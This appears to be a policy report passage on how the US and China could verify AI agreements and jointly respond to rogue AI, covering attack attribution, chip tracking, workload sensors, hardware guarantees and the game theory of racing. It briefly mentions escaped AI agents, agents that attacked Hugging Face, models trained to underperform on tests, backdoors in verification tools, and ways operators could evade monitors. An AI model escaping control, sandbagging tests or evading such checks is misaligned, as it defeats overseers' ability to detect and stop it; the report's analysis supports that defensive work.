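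A government that truthfully blames a rogue AI for an attack may not be believed, because a guilty government could say the same thing. The Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in 2023 shows how this can happen. China said it was a civilian airship that the wind had blown off course. American officials concluded that it was built for spying, but Mark Milley, then the country's top general, later said that the wind had probably carried it there, so part of China's account was probably true.

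Governments have trouble convincing even their own citizens that an incident was not a foreign attack. After a series of outages in November 2026, the US government insisted that no foreign government was behind them. AND Magazine reported that Democratic senators demanded to know what caused an order that had grounded flights, and that one called for an independent investigation. Zvi mocked the repeated assurances that each new incident was not a cyberattack. The assurances may have been true, but a foreign rival would have more reason to doubt them than an American senator would.

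### Making a true report believable

The Straits Times reported that Christopher LaRoche, in his *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article of 15 November 2026, called an AI hotline "a step in the right direction" for governments that need to assure each other that no attack is under way. A hotline can deliver that assurance quickly but cannot make it credible, because a government that had launched an attack could send the same message as one that had not. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes the planned US-China channel as a voluntary confidence-building measure with no means of verification or enforcement.

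To use invented numbers, suppose Beijing thinks a rogue AI and Washington are equally likely to be behind an attack from American servers. Suppose also that Washington would certainly deny ordering the attack if it were innocent, and would still deny it 90% of the time if it were guilty. A denial should then raise Beijing's estimate that a rogue AI is responsible from 50% to only about 53%.

Suppose Washington has promised in advance to open the relevant logs and cut off the attacking machines within a day. An innocent government keeps the promise 70% of the time, and a guilty one only 10%, because keeping it would expose or end its operation. Beijing's estimate that Washington is innocent should then rise from 50% to about 88% if Washington keeps its promise, and fall to 25% if it doesn't. An innocent government that held back its logs to protect other secrets would look guilty, so the promise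 should cover only what an innocent government could safely provide.

A commitment is useful if an innocent government could keep it with little sacrifice but a guilty one could not. Cutting off the machines meets this test fairly well, since it would stop an attack in progress, but it is weaker evidence of innocence if the attacker has already done the damage it wanted. If the agents have spread to machines the accused government cannot reach, that government could instead help the victim find and block the agents.

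Governments could also warn each other before risky tests. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, Al-Sayed (2026) discusses the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a model for an AI channel, provided the new channel avoids their limitations. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the centres in 1987. They operate around the clock and carry notices that the two sides have agreed in advance to send. A 1988 agreement, for example, requires at least 24 hours' notice before either side launches a long-range ballistic missile. Russia said in 2023 that it would keep giving this notice even after suspending its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States.

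If Washington had told Beijing that a company was about to test a thousand hacking agents, Beijing would find it easier to believe a later report that some had escaped. But a government could schedule a real attack to coincide with such a test. Companies may also run so many tests that officials stop reading the notices.

Developers could protect their logs from later forgery by sending a digital fingerprint of each day's records to an organisation in another country. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents, but altered logs would no longer match it, so a match would show that nobody had rewritten the records after the attack. The records could still be incomplete, and a state planning an attack would probably use computers outside the scheme.

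A state would gain less from blaming its own attack on a rogue AI if it had to pay for the damage either way. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid three million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed. A similar rule for AI would make a false claim of accident expensive, although a government might think a successful attack worth the money. The rule could also tempt a government whose AI really had gone rogue to keep quiet if nobody had traced the incident to it.

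By contrast, under a promise that only people may order attacks, a state could not excuse an attack merely by saying that its military AI had acted alone, because giving the AI that freedom would itself break the promise. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding suggests a promise of this kind, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government included it in a written statement after the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Without such scenarios, officials will find it hard to specify which decisions people must make.

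The two governments would also need investigators both trusted. After an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* in 2010, South Korea brought in experts from Australia, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. They blamed a North Korean torpedo. North Korea denied it, and China did not endorse the finding. The United States and China could choose a joint team before an incident, with technical staff from both countries and from others they both accept. They could also agree in advance on which records the team could see. The team could still take days or weeks to reach its findings, so it would help only if leaders were willing to wait.

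## Checking that a rival keeps its promises

A joint team could investigate an attack, but governments that share safeguards would also want to check before any attack that the other side had installed the safeguards it promised. Four promises would matter most. The ratings in the table are this report's own judgments.

| Promise | How inspectors might check it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Large data centres are on a shared register | Compare the register with satellite images, power use and chip sales | Moderate for large sites, hard for small or hidden ones |
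| Fail-safes are installed and work | Watch a drill | Easy, if inspectors can enter the site |
| The state reports serious incidents | Compare its reports with alarm records and staff accounts | Hard |
| Nobody runs a dangerous system in secret | Check the work of declared machines and search for undeclared ones | Hard at declared sites, very hard elsewhere |

To check a fail-safe, inspectors could pick a group of machines at short notice, ask the operator to shut them off, and check that power use and network traffic stop. This drill would reveal almost nothing about the AI models on the machines. But it would show only that the fail-safe worked that day, so inspectors might also leave seals and cameras on the controls.

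Incident reports are harder to check, because inspectors can't examine a report that was never filed. They could instead read the records of a developer's monitoring tools. At OpenAI, they would have found the June alarm that staff had judged harmless, but no alarm for the Medicare breach.

Most research concerns the use of computing power. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide this problem into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work matches the operator's description and follows the rules, and that no undeclared work is taking place at known or hidden data centres. The paper covers projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, but a rogue AI might need far fewer chips.

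### Counting and locating chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech way to track AI chips. Each country registers where its chips are and who owns them. Inspectors visit the data centres, check the identity numbers of a random sample of chips, and install cameras to make sure none leave. Scher and Thiergart thought governments could start within a year if they had the political will.

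Arms control provides a precedent. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside a plant in Utah. Both groups checked vehicles large enough to carry a missile. AI chips would be harder to monitor because they are small enough to carry in a rucksack.

Inspectors learn how many chips a country has and how it protects them. They could learn much more if the AI machines shared a building with military projects, so Scher and Thiergart suggest housing them separately.

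A chip could also help to prove its location. A trusted server sends it a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within five milliseconds of the server sending its message can be at most about 500 kilometres away. The operator can delay a reply but cannot speed it up. However, anyone who extracted the key could put it in another machine, which could then sign replies as if it were the chip.

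*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends this technique for enforcing American export controls. That would also test the technique before a treaty had to rely on it. China might not welcome the test. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had such features.

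### Recording work and re-running samples

A chip's location says little about what it is doing. To check that, data centres could keep records of their work for inspectors to test by repeating some of it:

1. The operator logs what each chip does and saves the state of the work at regular intervals, which divides it into segments.
2. The operator sends the inspectors a digital fingerprint of every segment, so that it cannot rewrite the records later.
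3. The inspectors choose some segments at random.
4. A small data centre that both sides trust re-runs those segments from the saved starting point and compares the results with the records.
5. The inspectors learn only whether the results match.

Suppose that 1% of the recorded segments are false and inspectors re-run 300 at random. The chance that all 300 are genuine is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment.

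The chance of finding a false segment depends heavily on the proportion that are false but hardly at all on the total number of segments, so 300 checks work about as well on a hundred million segments as on a hundred thousand. If only 0.1% are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks would raise this to 96%.

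Small proportions matter because large data centres do so much work. In a month, 1% of the capacity of 10,000 H100 chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²³ operations at full speed, more than twice the draft treaty's limit for further training of an existing model. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, 0.1% of the capacity could do the same amount of work.

The 95% figure also holds only if re-running a false segment always exposes it. The same AI computation can give slightly different results each time it is run, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a forger could exploit this. If half of the forgeries passed, 300 checks would have only a 78% chance of catching one.

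Inspectors could then do what researchers call compute accounting. They would add up the chip hours the operator had explained and check whether the unexplained hours were enough for a forbidden project.

The hardest part may be agreeing on the trusted data centre, which would have to handle the operator's code and model weights. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order" because the code and weights could be among a government's most sensitive secrets.

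### Checks that do not need the code

A sensor outside the chip reveals less. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) describe clamping a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished between training, running a trained model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen before. An operator can forge the readings a chip reports about itself more easily than those from a probe the inspectors own.

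Gargiulo and Kulp also tried to disguise training in four ways. An improved detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed small training updates with ordinary use of the model, and the detector caught it only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a check for the brief dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, which a state might accept.

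*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a detector that needs no examples of forbidden work. Inspectors record the chip doing its declared work, and the detector flags anything that looks different. It caught all 188 bursts of training that Kimpson hid among ordinary work, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could ignore most of them by responding only when many chips trigger alarms at once, since a large training run uses thousands of chips together.

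The detector's main weakness is that a dishonest operator could contaminate the original recording. Kimpson tested this by mixing 18 five-second samples of training with 340 samples of permitted work. The detector then missed one kind of hidden training completely, and raised no false alarms that would have hinted at the problem. It still caught undisguised training, so testing it with some did not reveal the problem either. Both experiments used only one chip, and nobody has shown that the method works across a whole data centre.

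Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large updates, whereas a chatbot's answers are small. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside it. The groups could still answer questions in text, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors would need to check the cables but not see the code. The limits would hamper legitimate work with images and video, and new training methods that exchange less data could get round them.

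Cankaya and colleagues would instead monitor the cables between a data centre and the outside world. Their device takes fingerprints of all the data that goes in or out, and inspectors can later ask the operator to produce the data behind any fingerprint. It also overwrites the unused parts of each message and evens out the timing between messages, because an operator could hide information in either. Each side watches the other's equipment through glass splitters that copy the light in the fibre, so neither has to trust the other's chips.

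Nobody has built this device. It would make the results of secret work inside the data centre hard to send out, but it would not stop the work itself. Some information could still leak in the wording of a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, an operator with 200,000 chips could smuggle out a terabyte, enough for a large model's weights, in less than three days.

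### What staff can report

People who work on a secret project can reveal activity that no sensor is in place to detect. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to use but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. But Scher and Thiergart say such programmes would probably be effective.

The chance that someone reports a violation depends heavily on the number of employees. If each of 200 employees independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With 20 employees, it would be 18%. A government that picked loyal staff and watched them closely could reduce both figures.

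Whistleblowers also need protection from their own state. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre, gave photographs of its secret weapons work to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. A treaty could let staff report to an office abroad and promise asylum to them and their families. It could limit the reports to treaty violations, so that no one could use the office to steal trade secrets.

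In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes that workers in an American government project could raise safety concerns anonymously through a representative. This might also bring unreported incidents to light, though a small team could probably guess who had complained.

The methods compare roughly as follows.

| Method | What it detects | What it reveals | How ready it is |
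|---|---|---|---|
| Register and inspections | Missing or extra chips at declared sites | Number and location of chips | Could start within a year |
| Timed replies | Chips that have moved | Rough location | Two to four years, on a 2024 estimate |
| Re-running samples | False records of work | Code and weights, to a trusted data centre | No trusted data centre exists |
| Power sensors | Work that differs from the declaration | Type of work | Tested on one chip |
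| Monitoring outside cables | Unexplained data going in or out | Fingerprints, and data when inspectors ask | Design only |
| Limits on connections | Equipment that could link chips for large training runs | Layout of the network | Needs small changes to existing equipment |
| Whistleblowers | Anything staff know about | Whatever they choose to report | Ready, but of uncertain effect |

### Data centres that nobody declared

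The sampling example applies only to recorded work. Suppose a country declares ten data centres, keeps accurate records at all of them, and runs an eleventh in secret. Inspectors could re-run 300 recorded segments, or every one, and find nothing false, because the secret work is not in the records.

Inspectors would have to find the eleventh site some other way. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has about 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch had located the data centres that hold 15% of them, but it looked only for large sites, so the rest are not necessarily hidden. It had traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could probably trace many of the others, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

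Satellites are good at finding large data centres, mainly because the sites' cooling equipment is easy to spot. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four of the smaller ones. The table shows why smaller sites matter. Its last column, calculated for this report, gives the time each site would need with every chip at full speed to reach 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit for training a new model.

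| H100 chips or equivalent | Power | Appearance | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Unusually large cooling plant for the building | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months |

Real training might take two or three times as long, but a site that looks like a hotel from the air could still break the limit within weeks. These descriptions also assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that inspectors could not rule out a hidden data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the larger size would be hard to conceal.

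Tracking new chips is easier than searching for hidden ones. Fewer than 20 factories made the most advanced AI chips when Scher and Thiergart wrote, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. If this worked, they would have to search only for chips sold before the agreement. China makes some AI chips itself, so its factories would have to accept the same inspections.

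Even then, a promise not to run a dangerous system in secret would still be very hard to check, because running a model takes much less computing power than training it. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring every copy might be possible, though very difficult, if each copy needed more than about 64 leading chips. They think it is probably infeasible for models that run on consumer hardware, such as the small ones in Anthropic's experiments.

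### Hardware-enabled guarantees

Some researchers would build the checks into the machines. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this "guarantee processor", which could work as follows:

1. It records facts about the chip's work, such as how many operations a training run has used.
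2. It combines them with signed records from other chips on the same project.
3. It gives inspectors a short, signed statement, for example that a model took fewer than 10²⁴ operations to train. The code, the weights and the exact number of operations stay secret.
4. If the parties have agreed to enforce a rule as well as check it, the processor blocks work that breaks the rule.
5. If someone tries to open the case, the device erases its secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip.

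Such devices could make it harder for a rogue AI to spread. They could encrypt a model's weights so that any copy, including a stolen one, would run only on approved chips. They could also require tests during training and stop a model whose abilities passed an agreed limit. But Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might train a model to do badly on these tests.

#### Who may change the rules

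The rules would need updating as AI changed. Petrie and colleagues say the power to update them could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states, with an authorisation rule like the one for a shared off switch.

Chips could be required to install an update every three months or so to keep working. This would prevent an operator from keeping old rules with known flaws. But like the expiring permits for a shared switch, the requirement could shut down useful machines. Petrie and colleagues mention a possible remedy: irrevocably allowing some kinds of work, which states could use to protect hospitals, for instance.

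An intruder or a rogue AI that stole the means of approving updates could change the rules on every chip, which is another reason to divide that power among several states. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the mechanism that responds to tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely and destroy a country's chips.

#### Tampering by states

The device would have to withstand a government that owned it and could take it apart in a laboratory. Existing products are not designed for this. Some processors already use a technique called confidential computing, which encrypts the data they are working on so that the company running the machine cannot read it. Under a treaty, the rival would physically host the machine, but according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one such system, its security model assumes that the host will not attack the hardware.

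Researchers exploited this weakness in 2025 with two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes. Both place a small device between a computer's memory and its socket. Because the processors encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way each time, the attackers could use the repetitions to extract secrets. Fixing this requires changing the processor. Machines in well-guarded data centres are safer, according to *TEE Anchor*, but this doesn't help if the guards work for the attacker.

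A state might also suspect that the manufacturer had hidden a flaw in the device. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the whole design and letting every party monitor production. This may not be enough, since *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026, cited by Cankaya and colleagues) concluded that no single way of checking chips gives sufficient assurance against a highly capable adversary.

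Some of the necessary components are becoming available, though. In 2025 Petrie and colleagues wrote that Nvidia's confidential computing did not yet work across several chips at once. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer version that encrypts the connections between chips.

#### Chips already sold

Millions of AI chips are already in use without a guarantee processor. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could develop a sealed case for existing chips in one to two years, and that making and fitting enough cases would take about another year. They thought designing more secure chips would take at least two years, and replacing most of the old ones more than another year. The work has not yet gone far enough for a treaty to rely on it.

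Fitting the cases would also require access to the chips. A government hiding a data centre would not invite engineers to modify it, so hardware guarantees would miss the same hidden chips that sampling would miss, until those chips wore out or became obsolete. Scher and Thiergart also warn that their methods would probably not withstand a superintelligent AI.

### Two nuclear precedents

Nuclear arms control shows that rivals can check each other's most dangerous technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency combines records of nuclear material with inspections, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Mauricio Baker's view that, with preparation, checking AI agreements could become about as manageable as checking nuclear ones, but adds that such comparisons have significant limits. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms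 Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more doubtful, because nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that independent experts can confirm. It argues that no comparable measurement shows in advance whether an AI system will cause harm.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is a good model for checking declared data centres. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. The Americans preferred to bury a cable near the bomb and estimate the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. Soviet experts preferred to measure the vibrations from a distance.

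In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear test in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in what is now Kazakhstan. Both sides could compare the two methods on the same explosions. In 1990 they agreed on new rules for checking the limit, and the treaty came into force that December, 16 years after they signed it.

The monitoring network for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty is designed to detect undeclared tests. Its roughly 300 working stations pick up vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The treaty has never come into force, but the network detected all six of North Korea's announced tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was smaller than a kiloton.

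AI has no equivalent of the monitoring network that detects nuclear tests. A nuclear explosion shakes the ground in other countries, so they can detect it without the testing government's cooperation, but a training run sends no such signal across borders. A small hidden data centre gives off heat and uses electricity, but so do thousands of ordinary buildings, which makes it hard to pick out. Nuclear verification is therefore an encouraging precedent for checking sites that inspectors can enter, but much less so for finding sites they do not know exist.

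The United States and China could run an AI version of the 1988 experiment without a treaty. Each could choose a data centre that held nothing secret and let the other install power sensors there. The host would run published models, sometimes hide a training run among them, and see whether the visitors noticed. This would test the sensors on thousands of chips, against people with a strong motive to hide the training. Both governments would also learn which ways of hiding it worked, so engineers would need time to fix the weaknesses before anyone relied on the sensors.

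## Why states with a common danger still distrust each other

Better sensors would make cheating harder, but a government might still refuse a shared safeguard. It might expect its rival to cheat anyway. It might also fear that someone will use the safeguard against the states that joined it, or that the information it shares will help a rival get ahead. Reducing one of these fears can make another worse. For example, inspections make cheating harder to hide, but they also let a rival's engineers see the host's machines.

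### Fear of cheating

Two states that would both like to hold back can still end up racing to build more powerful AI. Suppose each must choose whether to race or hold back, without knowing what the other will choose. The table gives invented payoffs for one state, and the other state's are the same.

| This state's choice | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
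| Race | 3 | 2 |

If one state holds back, the other gets 4 by also holding back and only 3 by racing, so neither gains by cheating. The danger is holding back alone, which yields 0. If *p* is the chance that the other state holds back, restraint yields 4*p* on average, and racing yields 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if *p* is more than 2/3.

If each state thinks the other is 60% likely to hold back, restraint has an expected payoff of 2.4 and racing 2.6. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the 4 they would each have got if both had held back. They race because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back, even though neither is trying to dominate the other.

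Early detection would help. If a restrained state discovered the cheating soon enough to restart its own programme, its payoff might be 1 instead of 0. Restraint would then be worth 1 + 3*p*, and the threshold would fall to 1/2, so two states that were each 60% confident in the other's restraint would both hold back. The time available to detect cheating depends on who is ahead. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, so Washington would probably have roughly that long to notice. Beijing might have less time, because the United States would be extending an existing lead if it cheated.

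A common danger also lowers the threshold for restraint, but only if governments believe in the danger. If they thought a race could easily produce a rogue AI, they might value mutual racing at 1 instead of 2. Restraint would then be better whenever *p* was above 1/2, even without early detection.

Trust is not enough if a state expects to gain a lot by racing alone. Suppose racing against a restrained rival is worth 5, because the winner could dominate the loser for good. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, so even a state that is certain its rival will hold back does better by racing. Early detection does not change this, because 1 is still less than 2.

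Penalties could restore the original threshold of 2/3. If a state that raced alone had an even chance of losing 4 to a penalty, its average payoff would drop from 5 to 3. But other states would have to impose the penalty before the cheat became too powerful to punish.

### Which game do governments think they are in?

Most public statements fit either game. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cites Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, as saying that a moratorium on AI would make the country lose its competitive edge over China. A politician might say this out of fear that the country would be the only one to hold back, or out of a desire for the advantage of racing alone. Bessent said it was important to stay ahead of China, but a country can want a lead for protection as well as for dominance.

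Behaviour would be better evidence. A state that prefers mutual restraint gains from being believed, so it has a reason to open its own laboratories to inspection as well as ask to inspect its rival's. When its rival visibly slows down, it should slow down too instead of pulling ahead. It should also be willing to trade an advantage, such as control over chips, for limits it can check. A state seeking dominance would have reason to refuse all of these, however good the checks were.

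The September 2026 agreement to hold a dialogue and set up an incident channel was a weak test of trust, because neither government had to give up anything important. The two governments may want different things or misjudge each other's aims. A state that would willingly hold back will still race if it is convinced its rival seeks dominance.

### Fear that a safeguard will be used against its members

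A shared switch that can halt a rogue AI can also halt AI systems that banks and factories need. A government able to use the switch could threaten to do so in a dispute over tariffs or territory. The threat might work without being carried out, and it would become more powerful as the target's economy grew more dependent on AI.

Governments have used shared infrastructure for purposes its founders did not have in mind. Banks set up SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, to carry payment messages. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, SWIFT cut off seven Russian banks on the European Union's orders. Many governments thought this was justified, but any state considering a shared AI switch would notice that the people with authority over it could also use it for a new purpose.

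The rule for authorising a halt determines which states can coerce others. If any two of three states can order a halt, two allies can threaten the third. If the United States and China each held one of the three keys, both would put pressure on whoever held the third. Requiring unanimity protects every member from an unwanted halt, but it also lets any member blackmail the rest. A state with few AI systems of its own could demand trade concessions in return for turning its key while copies of a rogue AI spread through other countries.

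An intruder who stole enough keys could halt the machines without any government's consent. An enemy might do this at the start of a war, when the victim needed its computers most. Armed forces would therefore probably refuse to connect their AI systems to the switch, which would then be unable to stop a rogue military AI.

States might also distrust the people who built the off switch. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that a rival helping to develop verification equipment could hide a backdoor in it and then fake compliance. Their warning is about joint research, but a backdoor in an off switch could be at least as damaging, because one state's machines might keep running when everyone else's halted. They suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws. That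 would help with a switch too, though it could not rule out a flaw added later in a factory.

A treaty could make coercion less attractive by having a halt lapse after 72 hours unless the holders renewed it, and by making states pay for the damage if they ordered a needless halt. But these rules might also make the holders hesitate when the danger was real. National switches would avoid most of the problem, but states could not use them to halt machines abroad.

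### Fear that shared information will help a rival

Rivals can share a safety device without sharing control of it. Bucknall and colleagues write that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The Americans also wanted Soviet weapons to be secure, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

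The study, published in April 2025, looks for similar opportunities in AI safety research. It uses four criteria to judge how risky it would be for rivals to work together. Cooperation could:

- make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways;
- improve a rival's AI more than one's own;
- reveal secrets about other important technology, such as weaknesses in a country's networks;
- give a collaborator the chance to do harm, for example by inserting backdoors.

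The researchers apply these criteria to four areas: verification mechanisms, protocols (written procedures and standards), infrastructure (such as shared computing power and research software) and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how safe it is).

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to a rival | Secrets revealed | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Unlikely in most cases | Often avoidable | Possibly details of chips and site security | Backdoors for faking compliance |
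| Protocols | Very little | Minimal | Avoidable by choosing less sensitive topics | No direct route, but states may skew standards in their favour |
| Infrastructure | Possible, since many tools have other uses | Possible, but harder to hide | Possibly details of national systems | Misuse of shared computers, or tampering |
| Evaluations | Unlikely to do so directly | Possible, through methods for getting the most out of a model | Serious for hacking tests, slight for tests of bias | Small for shared test questions, larger if testers get access to models |

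Bucknall and colleagues conclude that states would find it easier to cooperate on verification research and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. They do not advise states to avoid the harder areas, parts of which carry little risk.

Evaluations can be sensitive because evaluators look for ways to improve a model's performance so they can learn the most it can do. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers later built this instruction into some of their products. A government that shared its best testing methods could therefore be teaching a rival how to improve its own models.

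The ranking is based on the researchers' judgement, not measurements. None of them worked at a Chinese institution, and Chinese experts might rank the areas differently. For instance, China might worry more than the United States about foreign inspectors seeing its chips, because it depends on a smaller supply of advanced ones. The researchers also did not compare how useful the areas would be, so the easiest work to share might do little to stop a rogue AI.

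Bucknall and colleagues suggest agreeing on what counts as an AI incident and on who should report what to whom. This is one of the easier tasks, and it would be useful immediately because the US-China incident channel lacks these rules. Writing them would not require either side to reveal anything about its models.

### Chips

The dispute between the United States and China over chips shows how one state's protection against cheating can look like coercion to the other. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department released a rule to prevent Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced American computing power in other countries. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that will give such companies more than a set amount of computing power.

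That amount equals the maximum computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running at full speed, they would take about 16 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit for training a new model. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them to serve Chinese customers above the rule's limit. Officials will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

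The American position makes sense without a treaty. The US government believes that advanced chips could strengthen China's military, and its existing restrictions would achieve little if Chinese companies could rent the same chips in Malaysia. In the game above, chip controls are partly insurance against a rival that races, and they also make it harder for the rival to race in secret.

A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of American law to control what happens in other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the consensus between Trump and Xi, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

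Beijing has a point about coercion, because Washington alone sets the rule's limit and grants the licences. The rule requires exporters and data centres to find out who their customers are and how much computing power they use. A shared register of compute would require the same checks, so a Chinese official could easily conclude that Washington would also control a shared system built on American chips.

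China also uses its control over supplies as leverage. It banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which the electronics and defence industries need. It later suspended the ban, but only until late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. American officials therefore have similar reason to worry about giving Beijing a key to a shared switch.

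The chip rule came at a bad time. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the same day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The first session of the AI safety dialogue was still to come, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggested that the disagreement might affect it.

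### Accusations of copying

The governments also accuse each other's companies of copying AI models through distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic said early in 2026 that Chinese companies were doing this to their models on a large scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said distillation let foreign developers release models that appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

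The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed American accusation in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had sent American models millions of requests since at least late 2024, partly through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew, but acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate research technique.

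China's commerce ministry called the US claims about AI distillation groundless and accused Washington of applying a double standard to a common industry practice, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry had said in July that many American companies distilled Chinese models, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. Distillation happens in the United States too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models.

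The ministry makes a good case that distillation is not wrong in itself, but its defence is weaker against the accusation that companies used intermediaries to get round access restrictions. The US agencies are accusing competitors of American companies, so Beijing is unlikely to accept their findings without independent evidence.

This quarrel makes it harder to cooperate against a rogue AI, because some of the records investigators need are also useful to companies trying to copy a model. The agencies say that Chinese companies collected the written reasoning of American models. Outside investigators used the same kind of record to work out why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If Washington gave Beijing thousands of pages of an escaped agent's reasoning to prove that nobody had ordered an attack, Chinese developers might use those pages to train a model. A joint investigation could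 reduce this risk by letting Chinese experts read the records in a secure room without taking copies.

### Suspicion of calls to slow down

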